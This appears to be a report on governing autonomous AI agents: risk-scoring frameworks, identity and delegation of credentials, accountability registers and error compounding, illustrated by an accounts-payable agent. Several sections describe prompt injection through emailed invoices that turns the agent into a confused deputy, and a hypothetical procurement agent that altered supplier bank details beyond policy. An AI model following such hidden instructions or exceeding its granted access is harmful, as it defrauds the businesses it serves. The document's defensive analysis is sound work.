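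The Berkeley profile also recognises this problem. In PPC Land's account, an agent's risk is "not merely the sum of its functions" because new and more serious threats can appear when capabilities combine. Some scoring methods still use a sum. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a tool score that adds up weights for an agent's tools, up to a cap. If the inbox has a weight of 2 and the payment system 5, the agent scores 7. If a currency converter with the same weight replaces the inbox, the score is still 7, although a fraudster can no longer reach the agent by email.

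Checking every pair of tools takes more work as tools are added, since four tools make six pairs and twenty make 190. A company could reduce the work by marking which tools bring in text from outsiders and which have serious effects, then examining only the pairs that join one kind to the other. For the accounts-payable agent, the company would first examine the inbox paired with the payment system, then the inbox paired with the ledger.

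### Scoring capabilities instead of tools

The Agentic Risk and Capability framework, by Khoo and colleagues, covers thirteen capabilities, such as "Code Execution" and "Business Transactions", along with the components and design of the system. Khoo and colleagues argue against basing governance on individual tools. Several search tools may do the same job, while a single connection to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, can let an agent read files, review changes and publish new code. Rules written for each product would soon be out of date.

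An organisation using the framework goes through four steps:

1. It lists the agent's capabilities.
2. It looks up the risks associated with them, and with the system's components and design, in a shared register.
3. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood.
4. It applies the recommended controls to risks that meet its minimum scores.

In one worked example, a research agent that searches the web has 38 possible risks. The company sets minimum scores of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves ten risks and 17 controls. Prompt injection through malicious websites qualifies, with 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, because attackers have already done it and need no access to the company's systems. A second example, an agent that builds web applications, has 48 possible risks, of which 25 remain. More remain than in the first example partly because this agent can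 do more and partly because the minimum for likelihood is lower.

The minimum scores save work, but they can exclude serious risks. A company that required a likelihood score of at least 4 would drop a risk with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 5, even though it could be catastrophic. The rule needs to consider impact and likelihood together so that the worst outcomes stay on the list.

The accounts-payable agent would have "Business Transactions", "File & Data Management" for the ledger and, if it used a sub-agent, "Agent Delegation". If it also replied to suppliers without review, it would have "Official Communication". There is no category for reading incoming email, and the closest fit is "Other Programmatic Interfaces", so an assessor could easily overlook the inbox as a route for fraud. Khoo and colleagues mention risks from two or more capabilities interacting, but as an example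 of risks that may remain after the controls are in place. In CSA's inventory, the issue comes up earlier, before the company has decided which tools to connect.

An organization can use both methods together. A list of capabilities is easier to maintain across hundreds of agents, and non-specialists can understand it more easily. The tool inventory records details that broad categories leave out, such as whether a payment login also allows an agent to add payees.

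Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score the whole agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including autonomy, action authority, system reach, blast radius (how many people or departments a failure could harm), reversibility and data sensitivity. A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high-risk tier, as does Level 5 on the Knight Institute scale.

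Liu and colleagues chose this rule because an average can hide a serious danger. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) instead uses a weighted average of autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and the rate at which a system's policy changes. It provisionally makes certain controls mandatory at 2.5 out of 3. With equal weights, an agent that scored 3 for actions that are hard to reverse, 2 for autonomy, 2 for blast radius and 1 for policy change would average 2.0, so those controls would not be mandatory.

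The TrustX rule has the opposite weakness, because it leaves very few agents in the low tier. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score as illustrations, four are high risk, three are medium and none is low. Even a code-completion tool that only makes suggestions is medium. They also calculate an average score, which they say helps to separate low from medium, but it can't affect the result. A low-risk agent must score 1 on every dimension, so an agent that averages 1.5 is already excluded from the low tier.

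They also give their illustrative transaction agent 1 for action authority, the score for a read-only or advisory system. This is puzzling because they describe it as the kind of system that executes purchases and payments, and their rubric gives 3 for "Full transaction execution authority". A score of 3 would move the agent from medium to high risk.

The accounts-payable agent would be high risk even if its $5,000 limit justified a score of only 2 for action authority. It scores 3 for system reach because it connects to a bank, which is a third-party system, and 3 for persistence because it keeps notes about suppliers from one month to the next. Its three highest scores are more useful to the company than the overall tier because each calls for different controls.

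### Moving an agent up or down

Under CSA's AG-MS.2, an organisation would promote or demote an agent between tiers based on its past performance. The accounts-payable agent might begin by drafting payments for a clerk, then send small ones itself after several good months. If it paid a duplicate invoice, it would go back to drafting.

How often to review the record depends on how much the agent can do alone. Reavis suggests that a Level 1 system might need a review only once a year, while a Level 4 system might need one every week. Even a weekly review would be too slow to stop an agent that was sending payments to a fraudster. Reavis also raises the possibility of automatic demotion, in which an agent that normally runs at Level 3 drops to Level 1 as soon as software detects an anomaly or a security incident begins.

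ExxonMobil's two scales make such changes simpler. Zheng and colleagues describe how an organisation could run a C4 system at A2, gain confidence in it, improve its ability to undo mistakes and then move it to A3. It could return the system to A2 if conditions changed. Neither move requires a new capability assessment, because only the permission changes.

An error-free record is limited evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent handles 1,000 invoices without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 0.3%. At 1,000 invoices a month, an error rate that high would mean about three bad payments a month. The calculation also assumes that future invoices will resemble past ones, and a fraudster will try to send something new. If a clerk corrected the agent's drafts before payment, the record measures their combined work and is weaker evidence about the agent alone.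 The company should count those corrections as errors when deciding whether to give the agent more autonomy.

### Agents that change scope while running

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* makes a more basic objection to fixed classes. It accepts that the Berkeley profile's autonomy levels, role-based permissions and least privilege are sound for a static deployment. But agents select tools, request permissions and delegate tasks in ways nobody specified at deployment. The profile itself acknowledges that an agent's scope can expand and contract with its objectives, so the paper argues that the profile should not rely on boundaries drawn in advance.

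The objection is convincing where a class rests on a single assessment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent's risk changes when its owner updates the model, adds tools or alters its credentials. Liu and colleagues admit that their scores are a static snapshot, and they recommend reassessment after significant changes. Feng and colleagues go further and propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's tools or environment could invalidate the certificate and require the developer to renew it.

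Reassessment is too slow for an agent that changes its plan mid-task. Suppose the accounts-payable agent can't find a purchase order and decides to look for it on a supplier's website, a step its assessors never considered. The reply to the Stanford objection is to enforce the limits at every tool call. Software outside the model compares each request with a list of permitted actions, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. The agent can still change its plan, but its request to open the website fails if the site isn't on the list. Reavis considers this enforcement essential, and calls a policy that restricts an AI to development systems "meaningless" if the AI can technically reach the live ones and nothing stops it.

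The Stanford critique recommends much the same solution. One of its controls blocks any action that is not on an approved list, and another does a dry run to compare the agent's intended actions with those the organisation has approved. Both require someone to decide on the approved actions beforehand, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Fixed limits can work for an agent with a changing scope if software checks them while the agent is running and the agent can't edit them or grant itself new credentials.

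Checks on individual calls can still miss harm that results from a series of permitted actions. Twenty payments of $4,900 would all pass a $5,000 limit but total $98,000. The Stanford critique proposes also capping how often an agent acts and how much it spends. Fraud is harder to catch with such caps. An agent might read a criminal's email, replace a supplier's bank details with the criminal's and pay a $3,200 invoice, all within its limits. To prevent this, the software would need a rule that covers the whole sequence, such as blocking payments to any account whose details came from an email until a person has phoned the supplier. A company is more likely to write that rule if its inventory already pairs the inbox with the payment system.

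## Delegated authority: identity, permissions and accountability

When the accounts-payable agent pays a bill, it uses authority that belongs to someone else. The bank's software never deals with the manager who set the agent up. It receives a request with credentials attached, such as a password or a digital key, and releases or blocks the money on that basis. A sub-agent adds another step between the manager and the request:

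1. An accounts manager authorises the agent to pay invoices of up to $5,000 that match a purchase order.
2. The company gives the agent credentials for the inbox, the purchasing system, the ledger and the bank. These may be the manager's own, those of a shared account, or the agent's.
3. The agent hands the reading of invoices to a sub-agent, along with some way of getting into the inbox.
4. The sub-agent makes its own tool calls, and each outside system accepts or refuses them according to the credentials it receives.

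Security specialists distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which settles what that party may do. Delegation can undermine both.

### How delegation goes wrong

The quickest way to connect an agent is to reuse a login that already works. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose team, short of time, connects it through an existing service account (a login for software) with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that break company policy and contracts renewed at outdated prices. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the changes automatically. Investigators have chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs, but none of these clearly explains what happened by itself. A real accounts-payable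 agent could easily have the same fault. If three programs share one account, the log shows that the account changed a supplier's details, but not which program did it.

Lending an agent an employee's login creates the same confusion between software and a person. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes this practice as common. Sharing a login weakens non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough that people can't credibly deny a transaction they made. A manager who has lent her login to an agent can blame it for a bad payment, whether or not the agent made it. Agents that employees run on their own computers, under their own accounts, can also reach whatever the employee can reach, and the company may have no central record that they exist.

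Outsiders can still trick an agent that has its own login. A program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority is called a "confused deputy". Computer scientist Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 after an incident with a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder, which contained the billing file. A user asked it to save output under a name that happened to be the billing file's, and it overwrote the billing records. The operating system had checked the compiler's permissions but not the user's.

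Prompt injection turns agents into confused deputies. A fraudster who emails an invoice with hidden instructions has no access to the company's bank account, but the agent does. If the agent follows the instructions, the bank correctly identifies the agent, confirms that it may schedule a payment of $3,200, and pays. Nobody has stolen a credential, and every permission check has worked as designed.

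Authority can also grow as agents pass work along. A parent agent might give a sub-agent its entire login because creating one with fewer permissions takes more effort, or the sub-agent might already have wider permissions from another job. If an accounts-payable agent that can't add payees asks a treasury agent that can to set up a new supplier, and the treasury agent complies, the accounts-payable agent has in effect added a payee without being authorized to. Spending limits can also multiply. If an agent that may spend $20,000 a day gives four sub-agents the same limit, the group can spend $100,000 a day.

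### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the person or system that operates it. The bank can then see which agent made a request and on whose behalf. An agent that uses the manager's password impersonates her. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the access-control vendor Permit.io, the NSA also advises developers to give every agent unique keys or certificates, and recommends a trusted registry of agents, with access denied to any identity not in it.

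Much of the technology already exists. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying software, can give the accounts-payable agent a cryptographic identity when it starts. The agent can then use OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting limited access, to obtain a token, which is a digital pass it presents with its requests to the ledger. The token might work only with the ledger and expire after fifteen minutes.

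Many developers instead give an agent a static API key, in effect a long-lived password for software. As NIST notes, the key doesn't prove who is using it, usually opens the whole service, and often ends up unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief can use a stolen key for months. A token that expires in fifteen minutes limits the damage, although an automated attack can do a lot in that time. NIST therefore also points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a protocol that ties a token to a private key, so that someone who copies the token from a log can't use it without the private key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

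People can still undo these protections by giving an agent a password when it asks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools, has a feature for requesting more information from the user during a task. NIST notes that MCP's documentation warns against using this feature for sensitive information.

Consumer services have less control over this because the customer chooses the agent. If the customer shares a password with the agent, the service may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that works on alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials that bind agents to their users, but NIST describes this work as in its early phases.

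### Narrowing permissions along the chain

Separate identities show who acted. To stop authority from growing, a company also needs a rule for each handover: a sub-agent gets a subset of its parent's permissions, for a shorter time, out of the same budget. If *P* stands for a set of permissions and *T* for an expiry time, then:

- *P*(sub-agent) ⊆ *P*(parent)
- *T*(sub-agent) < *T*(parent)
- *s* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*

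In the last line, *B* is the parent's budget, *s* is what the parent itself has spent, and each *b* is the share it has set aside for one of its *n* sub-agents. The rule holds for a chain of any length, because each sub-agent's permissions are a subset of its parent's and so can't exceed what the manager originally granted.

If a sub-agent has rights from another job, the company should also require that both the parent and the sub-agent have permission for any delegated request. The treasury agent could then still add payees for the treasury department, but not on behalf of the accounts-payable agent.

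For a sub-agent that only reads invoices, the grants might look like this:

| | Accounts manager | Accounts-payable agent | Invoice-reading sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Read and send | Read | Read one message, the new invoice |
| Purchasing system | Search and create orders | Search | None |
| Ledger | Add, change and approve entries | Add and change entries | None |
| Payments | Up to $50,000 each | Up to $5,000 each and $20,000 a day | None |
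| Tool calls | No set limit | 2,000 a day | 20 of the agent's 2,000 |
| Expiry | When the manager leaves the post | End of the working day | Five minutes |

The sub-agent's share of the payment budget is zero because it never pays anyone. It still uses computing time, so the limit of 20 tool calls prevents it from looping indefinitely. If the company suspends the main agent, a token already issued to the sub-agent might keep working, but its short expiry limits this to five minutes.

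Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank details. If the sub-agent follows it and sends the request to the ledger, the ledger rejects the request because the sub-agent's token covers a single email. With a shared service account, the change would have gone through. The log records the attempt under the sub-agent's name.

The fraudster could still succeed if the sub-agent includes the false bank details in its report to its parent. The parent might then send the money using its own valid authority. Narrowing the sub-agent's permissions doesn't prevent this, because the parent is supposed to pay invoices. The company could restrict the report to fixed fields, such as the invoice number, order number, date and amount, and have the payment system take bank details only from an approved supplier list. The report could still contain a false amount, but the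 parent checks amounts against the purchase order.

Narrow permissions can also block legitimate work. An invoice may refer to an earlier email that the sub-agent can't open. Giving the sub-agent access to the whole inbox would solve the problem but bring back much of the risk. It is better to let it request that one message and have the identity software approve the request, without interrupting a manager, if the parent agent has access to the message.

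NIST describes several specifications that could support such a system. Rich Authorization Requests let software request narrower permissions than general access to payments. Transaction Tokens, still in development, are meant to carry the details of an authorisation through a series of people and agents so that it narrows with each handover. The ledger can read a permission or an expiry time from the token itself, but budgets are harder because the payment system also needs a running total of what the parent and all its sub-agents have spent.

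### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST is working on these problems through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the concept paper published in February, propose a project with five areas of interest:

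- identifying agents so that access systems can distinguish them from people
- granting them permissions and enforcing the limits
- linking them to the users who delegated authority to them
- logging their actions under their own identities
- tracking where their prompts and data came from

Tracking where data came from is most relevant to the confused deputy problem, because a rule that blocks payments to bank details taken from an email works only if the payment system can identify their source.

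Booth and colleagues also asked the public questions that existing standards don't settle. One is how to apply least privilege to an agent whose necessary actions may be unpredictable at deployment. Another is how a company should decide whether a user may see an agent's answer when it combines records from several databases and is more sensitive than any one of them. They also asked whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or last only for one task.

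The project will start with agents inside organisations, where the owner controls both the agent and the systems it uses. The candidate uses are office work, security analysis and software development. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. This limit makes the project more manageable, but the accounts-payable agent routinely deals with outsiders, and some of the invoices it reads may come from suppliers' agents.

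The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to a conference session description, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In an August post that drew on them, NIST argued that most of the problems are old ones that existing standards can already reduce. NIST also promised a follow-up on principles for agent design, which Booth and three co-authors published on 27 October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Both are blog posts and lack the standing of a NIST standard. The planned end product is a practice guide with a working example. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments", and NCCoE has replaced the fixed comment period with a rolling one.

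Other bodies are at a similar stage. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that US government agencies had no unified system for establishing AI agents' identities (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, recently held an exploratory session on tracing delegation by agents. Flanagan writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that much of the discussion there wasn't particularly new, because standards groups have worked on delegation and accountability for decades.

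### CSA's registers and monitoring

Identity software can prove that a particular agent sent a payment. A company also has to decide which person is accountable for the agent. CSA's draft profile covers this in AG-GV.2, which deals with oversight boundaries and an accountability register. An oversight boundary defines which decisions people must make. For the accounts-payable agent, these might be payments over $5,000, new payees and changes to bank details. The register might name the head of accounts payable as the agent's owner, with a deputy to cover holidays and a contact at the software supplier.

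The owner also needs the power to change the agent's permissions and switch it off. If the company named a junior clerk in the register who could do neither, it would have someone to blame, but the agent would be no safer.

AG-GV.3 adds a live inventory of agents. NIST's Govern 1.6 already recommends an inventory of AI systems, but a list that staff update every quarter would miss a sub-agent that exists for five minutes. Larger organisations may also lose track of permanent agents. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) calls this "agent sprawl", in which departments and vendors add agents that duplicate one another, have unclear owners and keep permissions after the original need has passed. The paper's remedy starts with a central registry that records each agent's abilities, its scope of practice and the individual or unit accountable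 for it.

Prakash and colleagues tested their full framework, which has four further layers of controls, by simulating three imaginary healthcare organisations. In the simulation, the framework reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance. This is weak evidence that it would work in a hospital, because the researchers assumed the probability of every event and the rate at which each type of governance would detect problems. The more useful finding is that the benefit depended heavily on continued effort, with about 80% of it disappearing when adoption stalled.

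An inventory that depends on staff remembering to update it will probably become inaccurate in the same way. The NSA's advice to deny access to unregistered agents would help prevent this. If the identity software issues credentials only to agents in the inventory, an agent can't log in until its department registers it. The software can also add a sub-agent's entry when it issues the token and close the entry when the token expires. It can't detect an agent that uses an employee's password, so the ban on sharing credentials still matters.

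CSA adds monitoring of delegation chains in AG-MS.3. For each tool call, a company could record the person who gave the authority, every agent that authority passed through, the permission used and the token from which the current one derives. Software could then raise an alert if a sub-agent had a permission its parent lacked or a token that expired later than its parent's, or if the record had a missing link. These alerts would help find older systems that don't enforce the narrowing rule, such as a treasury agent still running on a shared account.

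Monitoring of this kind may not catch a confused deputy. If a fraudster tricks the accounts-payable agent into sending $3,200, the record will show a manager, an authorised agent and a permitted payment. A reader commenting on NIST's August post made a similar point, that the work can move away from what the person intended even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. The record would still help investigators, particularly if it also showed which email the bank details came from.

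A log that links every action an agent takes to the employee who authorised it could also show how that employee spends the day. The Berkeley profile acknowledges that comprehensive logging can amount to continuous surveillance, according to PPC Land. It recommends recording only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypting the logs and setting a maximum period for keeping them.

### Berkeley's division of duties

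CSA's register assigns responsibility within one organisation. The Berkeley profile's duties for developers, vendors, buyers and users extend across several. For the accounts-payable agent, they might work out as follows:

| Party | Duty in the Berkeley profile, as PPC Land describes it | For the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Safe planning, reasoning and tool use | Train the model to resist instructions hidden in invoices |
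| Vendor | Security assessments and openness about risks | Test the inbox and payment tools together and report the results |
| Enterprise buyer | Risk assessments, and contract terms that cover agents | Require separate credentials for every sub-agent |
| End user | Clear objectives, review of approval requests, and feedback on oversight policies | Read each request before approving it and report the confusing ones |

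The division works best when a different party fills each of the four roles. A company that builds its own agent on another firm's model is both vendor and buyer, so no outsider checks its security assessment. The end user is usually an employee with little control over the design, and a clerk can't carefully review 200 approval requests a day. The employer, as buyer, should therefore be responsible for keeping the number of requests manageable.

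The profile also suggests binding an agent to a real-world identity, such as a corporation or a person. SpruceID, a digital identity company, similarly recommended in its comments to NIST that each agent's delegation chain lead back to a responsible legal person. This would prevent a firm from blaming a harmful payment on software that belongs to nobody, but it would not determine how much each party should pay for the harm.

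*Agentic Accountability*, by the independent researcher Bahidika (2026), proposes dividing responsibility in proportion to control. The developer would be responsible for foreseeable failures, the deployer (the organisation that sets the agent up for a particular use) for how it configures the agent, and the user for the goals they set. Responsibility for unforeseeable failures would fall to the party best placed to insure against them, typically the deployer.

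Bahidika's examples show how shares of responsibility can change. If a retailer's agent misreads a request and gives a customer an undeserved refund, the retailer bears most of the responsibility because it set the refund limit and approval rules. But if a personal assistant agent with access to someone's bank account misunderstands a vague instruction and sends money to the wrong recipient, Bahidika puts most of the responsibility on the developer for shipping a product that could access a bank account without requiring approval for transfers. The user bears a smaller share for granting access.

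### When several firms' agents cause one harm

Bahidika's examples each involve a single agent, but a fraud could involve agents at three firms. In a hypothetical $4,800 case, a criminal manipulates a supplier's billing agent into putting new bank details on a genuine invoice. The invoice arrives from the supplier's real address with a valid order number, so the customer's accounts-payable agent updates its records and schedules the payment. The bank's screening agent detects that the account name differs from the supplier's, rates the difference as minor and releases the money.

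Suppose all three firms have followed CSA's draft. Each has a named owner for its agent, an up-to-date inventory and a complete delegation record. Investigators can quickly find the three owners and, if the firms used a common transaction number, combine the records. They will then know what happened, but not who should bear the loss. SpruceID's rule doesn't settle that either, because the three delegation chains lead back to three legal persons.

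Dividing the loss in proportion to control requires a way to measure control. The supplier controlled the invoice, the customer controlled its supplier records, and the bank controlled the release of the money. An arbitrator could set their shares at 50%, 30% and 20%, or $2,400, $1,440 and $960, but nothing in the three registers supports those percentages over any others. Bahidika's rule for unforeseeable failures is no easier to apply, since all three firms are deployers.

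According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile acknowledges that greater autonomy and complex behaviour across several systems make it harder to attribute actions and liability. Naming an owner is still useful because the firms need to know whom to call, who can suspend each agent and who will preserve the logs, but it doesn't determine how they share the cost.

Firms can settle some of this beforehand by contract. The customer and the supplier might agree that whoever acts on changed bank details without calling a known number bears the loss. This would put the loss on the party that can most easily prevent the fraud, and it would give the owner of the accounts-payable agent a strong reason to block such changes until someone has made the call. But the agreement would bind only those two firms. The bank has its own terms with the customer and perhaps no contract with the supplier, so a dispute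 over the bank's share of the loss would have to be settled on some other basis.

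## Errors that compound over many steps

An agent with the right permissions can still do a job badly. If the accounts-payable agent misreads an invoice, it may carry the mistake into the ledger, the payment and its notes about the supplier. A longer job also gives the agent more chances to make a first mistake.

### Success over many steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of getting the first two steps right is *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting all of them right is:

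P(success) = *p*ⁿ

If the agent or the software around it repairs a share *r* of the errors before they do any harm, a step goes wrong for good with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). The formula becomes:

P(success) = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

| Steps | 99% per step, no repair | 99% per step, 90% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

Repairing 90% of errors has the same effect as using a model that makes a tenth as many. A company that buys its model from someone else can't do much about the model's error rate, *p*, but it can raise the share of errors that get repaired, *r*, by adding checks.

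Real agents violate the formula's assumption that steps are independent. For example, one supplier's odd invoice layout might cause most of a month's reading errors. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a similar pattern in software tasks. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a failed job helps if failures are random, but not if the agent always fails that task.

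Agents also correct themselves, as the accounts-payable agent did when it searched the inbox to explain a $300 mismatch. But a single value of *r* doesn't reflect how much easier some errors are for them to catch than others. An amount of $32,000 on a $3,200 order is much easier to notice than a wrong but plausible order number.

Finally, the formula treats all failures alike, so a misspelt description in the ledger counts as much as a payment to the wrong company. An agent that loses ten payments in 1,000 invoices is unusable, but the formula gives it the same result as a good agent that makes ten harmless typos.

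### Task length and time horizons

Counting steps is awkward because one agent may do in a single tool call what another does in five. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measures a task by how long a person would need for it. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of that human time. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, like the radioactivity of a sample:

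P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the task length at which half of attempts succeed. This formula is equivalent to the step formula. If each step takes a person one minute and the agent gets 99% of steps right, *h* is about 69 minutes.

The longest task an agent can do with reliability *R* is *h* × log₂(1/*R*). For an agent with an *h* of 10 hours, this gives:

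| Required reliability | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

METR calls *h* the "50% time horizon". To measure it, METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs an agent several times on each task, and fits a curve to the results. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, so a company can't use it to decide how long to leave an agent running. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people.

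In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because few tasks were hard enough to test the model. Only 31 of the 228 tasks METR (2026) was using would take a person eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

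On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the week is 40 hours, Ord's formula gives 80% reliability on tasks of up to about 13 hours and 99% on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

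These figures don't transfer directly to accounts payable, because most of METR's tasks have answers that software can check. The update also included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on them. For example, models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. In accounts payable, matching an invoice to an order is easy to check, but deciding whether a vague email from a manager approves an extra charge takes judgment.

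The trend in time horizons is also more certain than their absolute length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Forecasters can tolerate such errors because they rely on the trend, but a company deciding how much work to give an agent needs accurate horizons.

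### Tests of the constant failure rate

Ord has since given up the constant rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, *k*:

P(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is the old formula. When it is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, a *k* of 0.6 instead of 1 raises the success rate on 20-hour tasks from 25% to 35%. But it shortens the 80% horizon from 3.2 hours to 1.5 hours and the 99% horizon from nine minutes to about 31 seconds.

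METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

It isn't certain that the failure rate falls, either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like these can't show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have an *h* of 1 hour and the other half an *h* of 100 hours, with a constant failure rate in each group. The agent succeeds at about 47% of 10-hour tasks. A single constant rate would then predict 22% success at 20 hours, but the agent succeeds at 44%, because nearly all the successes come from the easy group.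 The failure rate seems to fall with task length even though it is constant within every task.

Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. The test used chains of simple sums, with each answer feeding into the next, so software could check every step. Qwen3-8B, an open model, worked through 100 chains eight times each at 24 steps, and eight times each with 24 more steps added to the end. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs (87%) but in 573 of 800 long runs (72%). A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, lost more than 31 percentage points when its chains grew from 48 steps to 96.

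For Qwen3-8B, most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (small pieces of text). When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its failure rate fell back to about that of a short chain. The tests used arithmetic puzzles and two fairly small models without tools, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a working agent. Still, the results give the company a reason to start each invoice as a new task with verified data instead of giving the agent a batch of fifty.

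Zhao also reanalysed METR's data and found no sign of a falling failure rate. The rate seemed to rise for some leading models, but that result depends on assuming that the early steps of a long task are as easy as those of a short one, which the experiments contradict.

The time a task takes a human may be a poor measure of how hard office work is for AI. Fithian (2026) reports in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, across 228 of METR's tasks, difficulty for AI hardly increases between two and 30 minutes of human time. Most invoices probably fall in that range. The company would learn more from running its agent on a few hundred of its own past invoices than from any published time horizon.

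### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

Checking every step seems like the obvious way to raise *r*. But an agent "may look harmless at each individual step" and still produce an unacceptable result, as Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, points out. This can happen without any fraud:

1. An invoice for $2,900 arrives for order 10872. The agent reads the number as 10827, which is another open order from the same supplier for the same amount.
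2. The agent looks up order 10827. The order exists, and the amount matches.
3. It records the invoice against order 10827 in the ledger.
4. It pays $2,900. The payment is under the limit and agrees with the ledger.
5. A week later the supplier sends a second copy of the invoice. The agent reads the number correctly this time, finds order 10872 unpaid and pays another $2,900.

Each step passes its check because the check compares it with a record that already contains the mistake. For example, a duplicate payment can match a ledger entry that the agent itself wrote incorrectly. A check on the whole sequence would use the original invoice instead. Before releasing the second payment, software could search all past payments for the same supplier and invoice number, regardless of which purchase order the agent had assigned them to.

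Step checks are still worth having. Koch cites the ToolSafe experiment, where step checks reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average and helped agents finish more of their legitimate tasks. Koch recommends asking whether any given control can take into account the steps taken so far, including work passed to sub-agents. Errors that spread between agents raise further problems, but checking against the original document helps with those too.

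### A consequence graph

CSA's draft profile deals with sequences in AG-MP.2, on action-consequence mapping. An organisation traces what each of an agent's actions could lead to, including the effects of later actions that build on it, and estimates how likely each outcome is. The tool inventory in AG-MP.1 lists what each tool can do by itself, and the graph adds what happens next. For a misread invoice, it might look like this, with invented probabilities:

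```
Agent misreads an invoice (1 in 100)
|
+-- 90% --> Order check finds a mismatch --> clerk corrects it
|
+-- 10% --> Agent enters the wrong details in the ledger
            |
            +--> Agent saves them in its notes
            |    --> later invoices from this supplier
            |
            +--> Agent schedules a payment for the next day
                 |
                 +-- 80% --> Staff cancel it --> no loss
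                 |
                 +-- 20% --> Bank sends the money
                             |
                             +-- 80% --> Supplier returns it
                             |
                             +-- 20% --> Company loses it
```

Multiplying the probabilities along the bottom route gives 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or one loss in 25,000 invoices. At 1,000 invoices a month, that is about one loss every two years.

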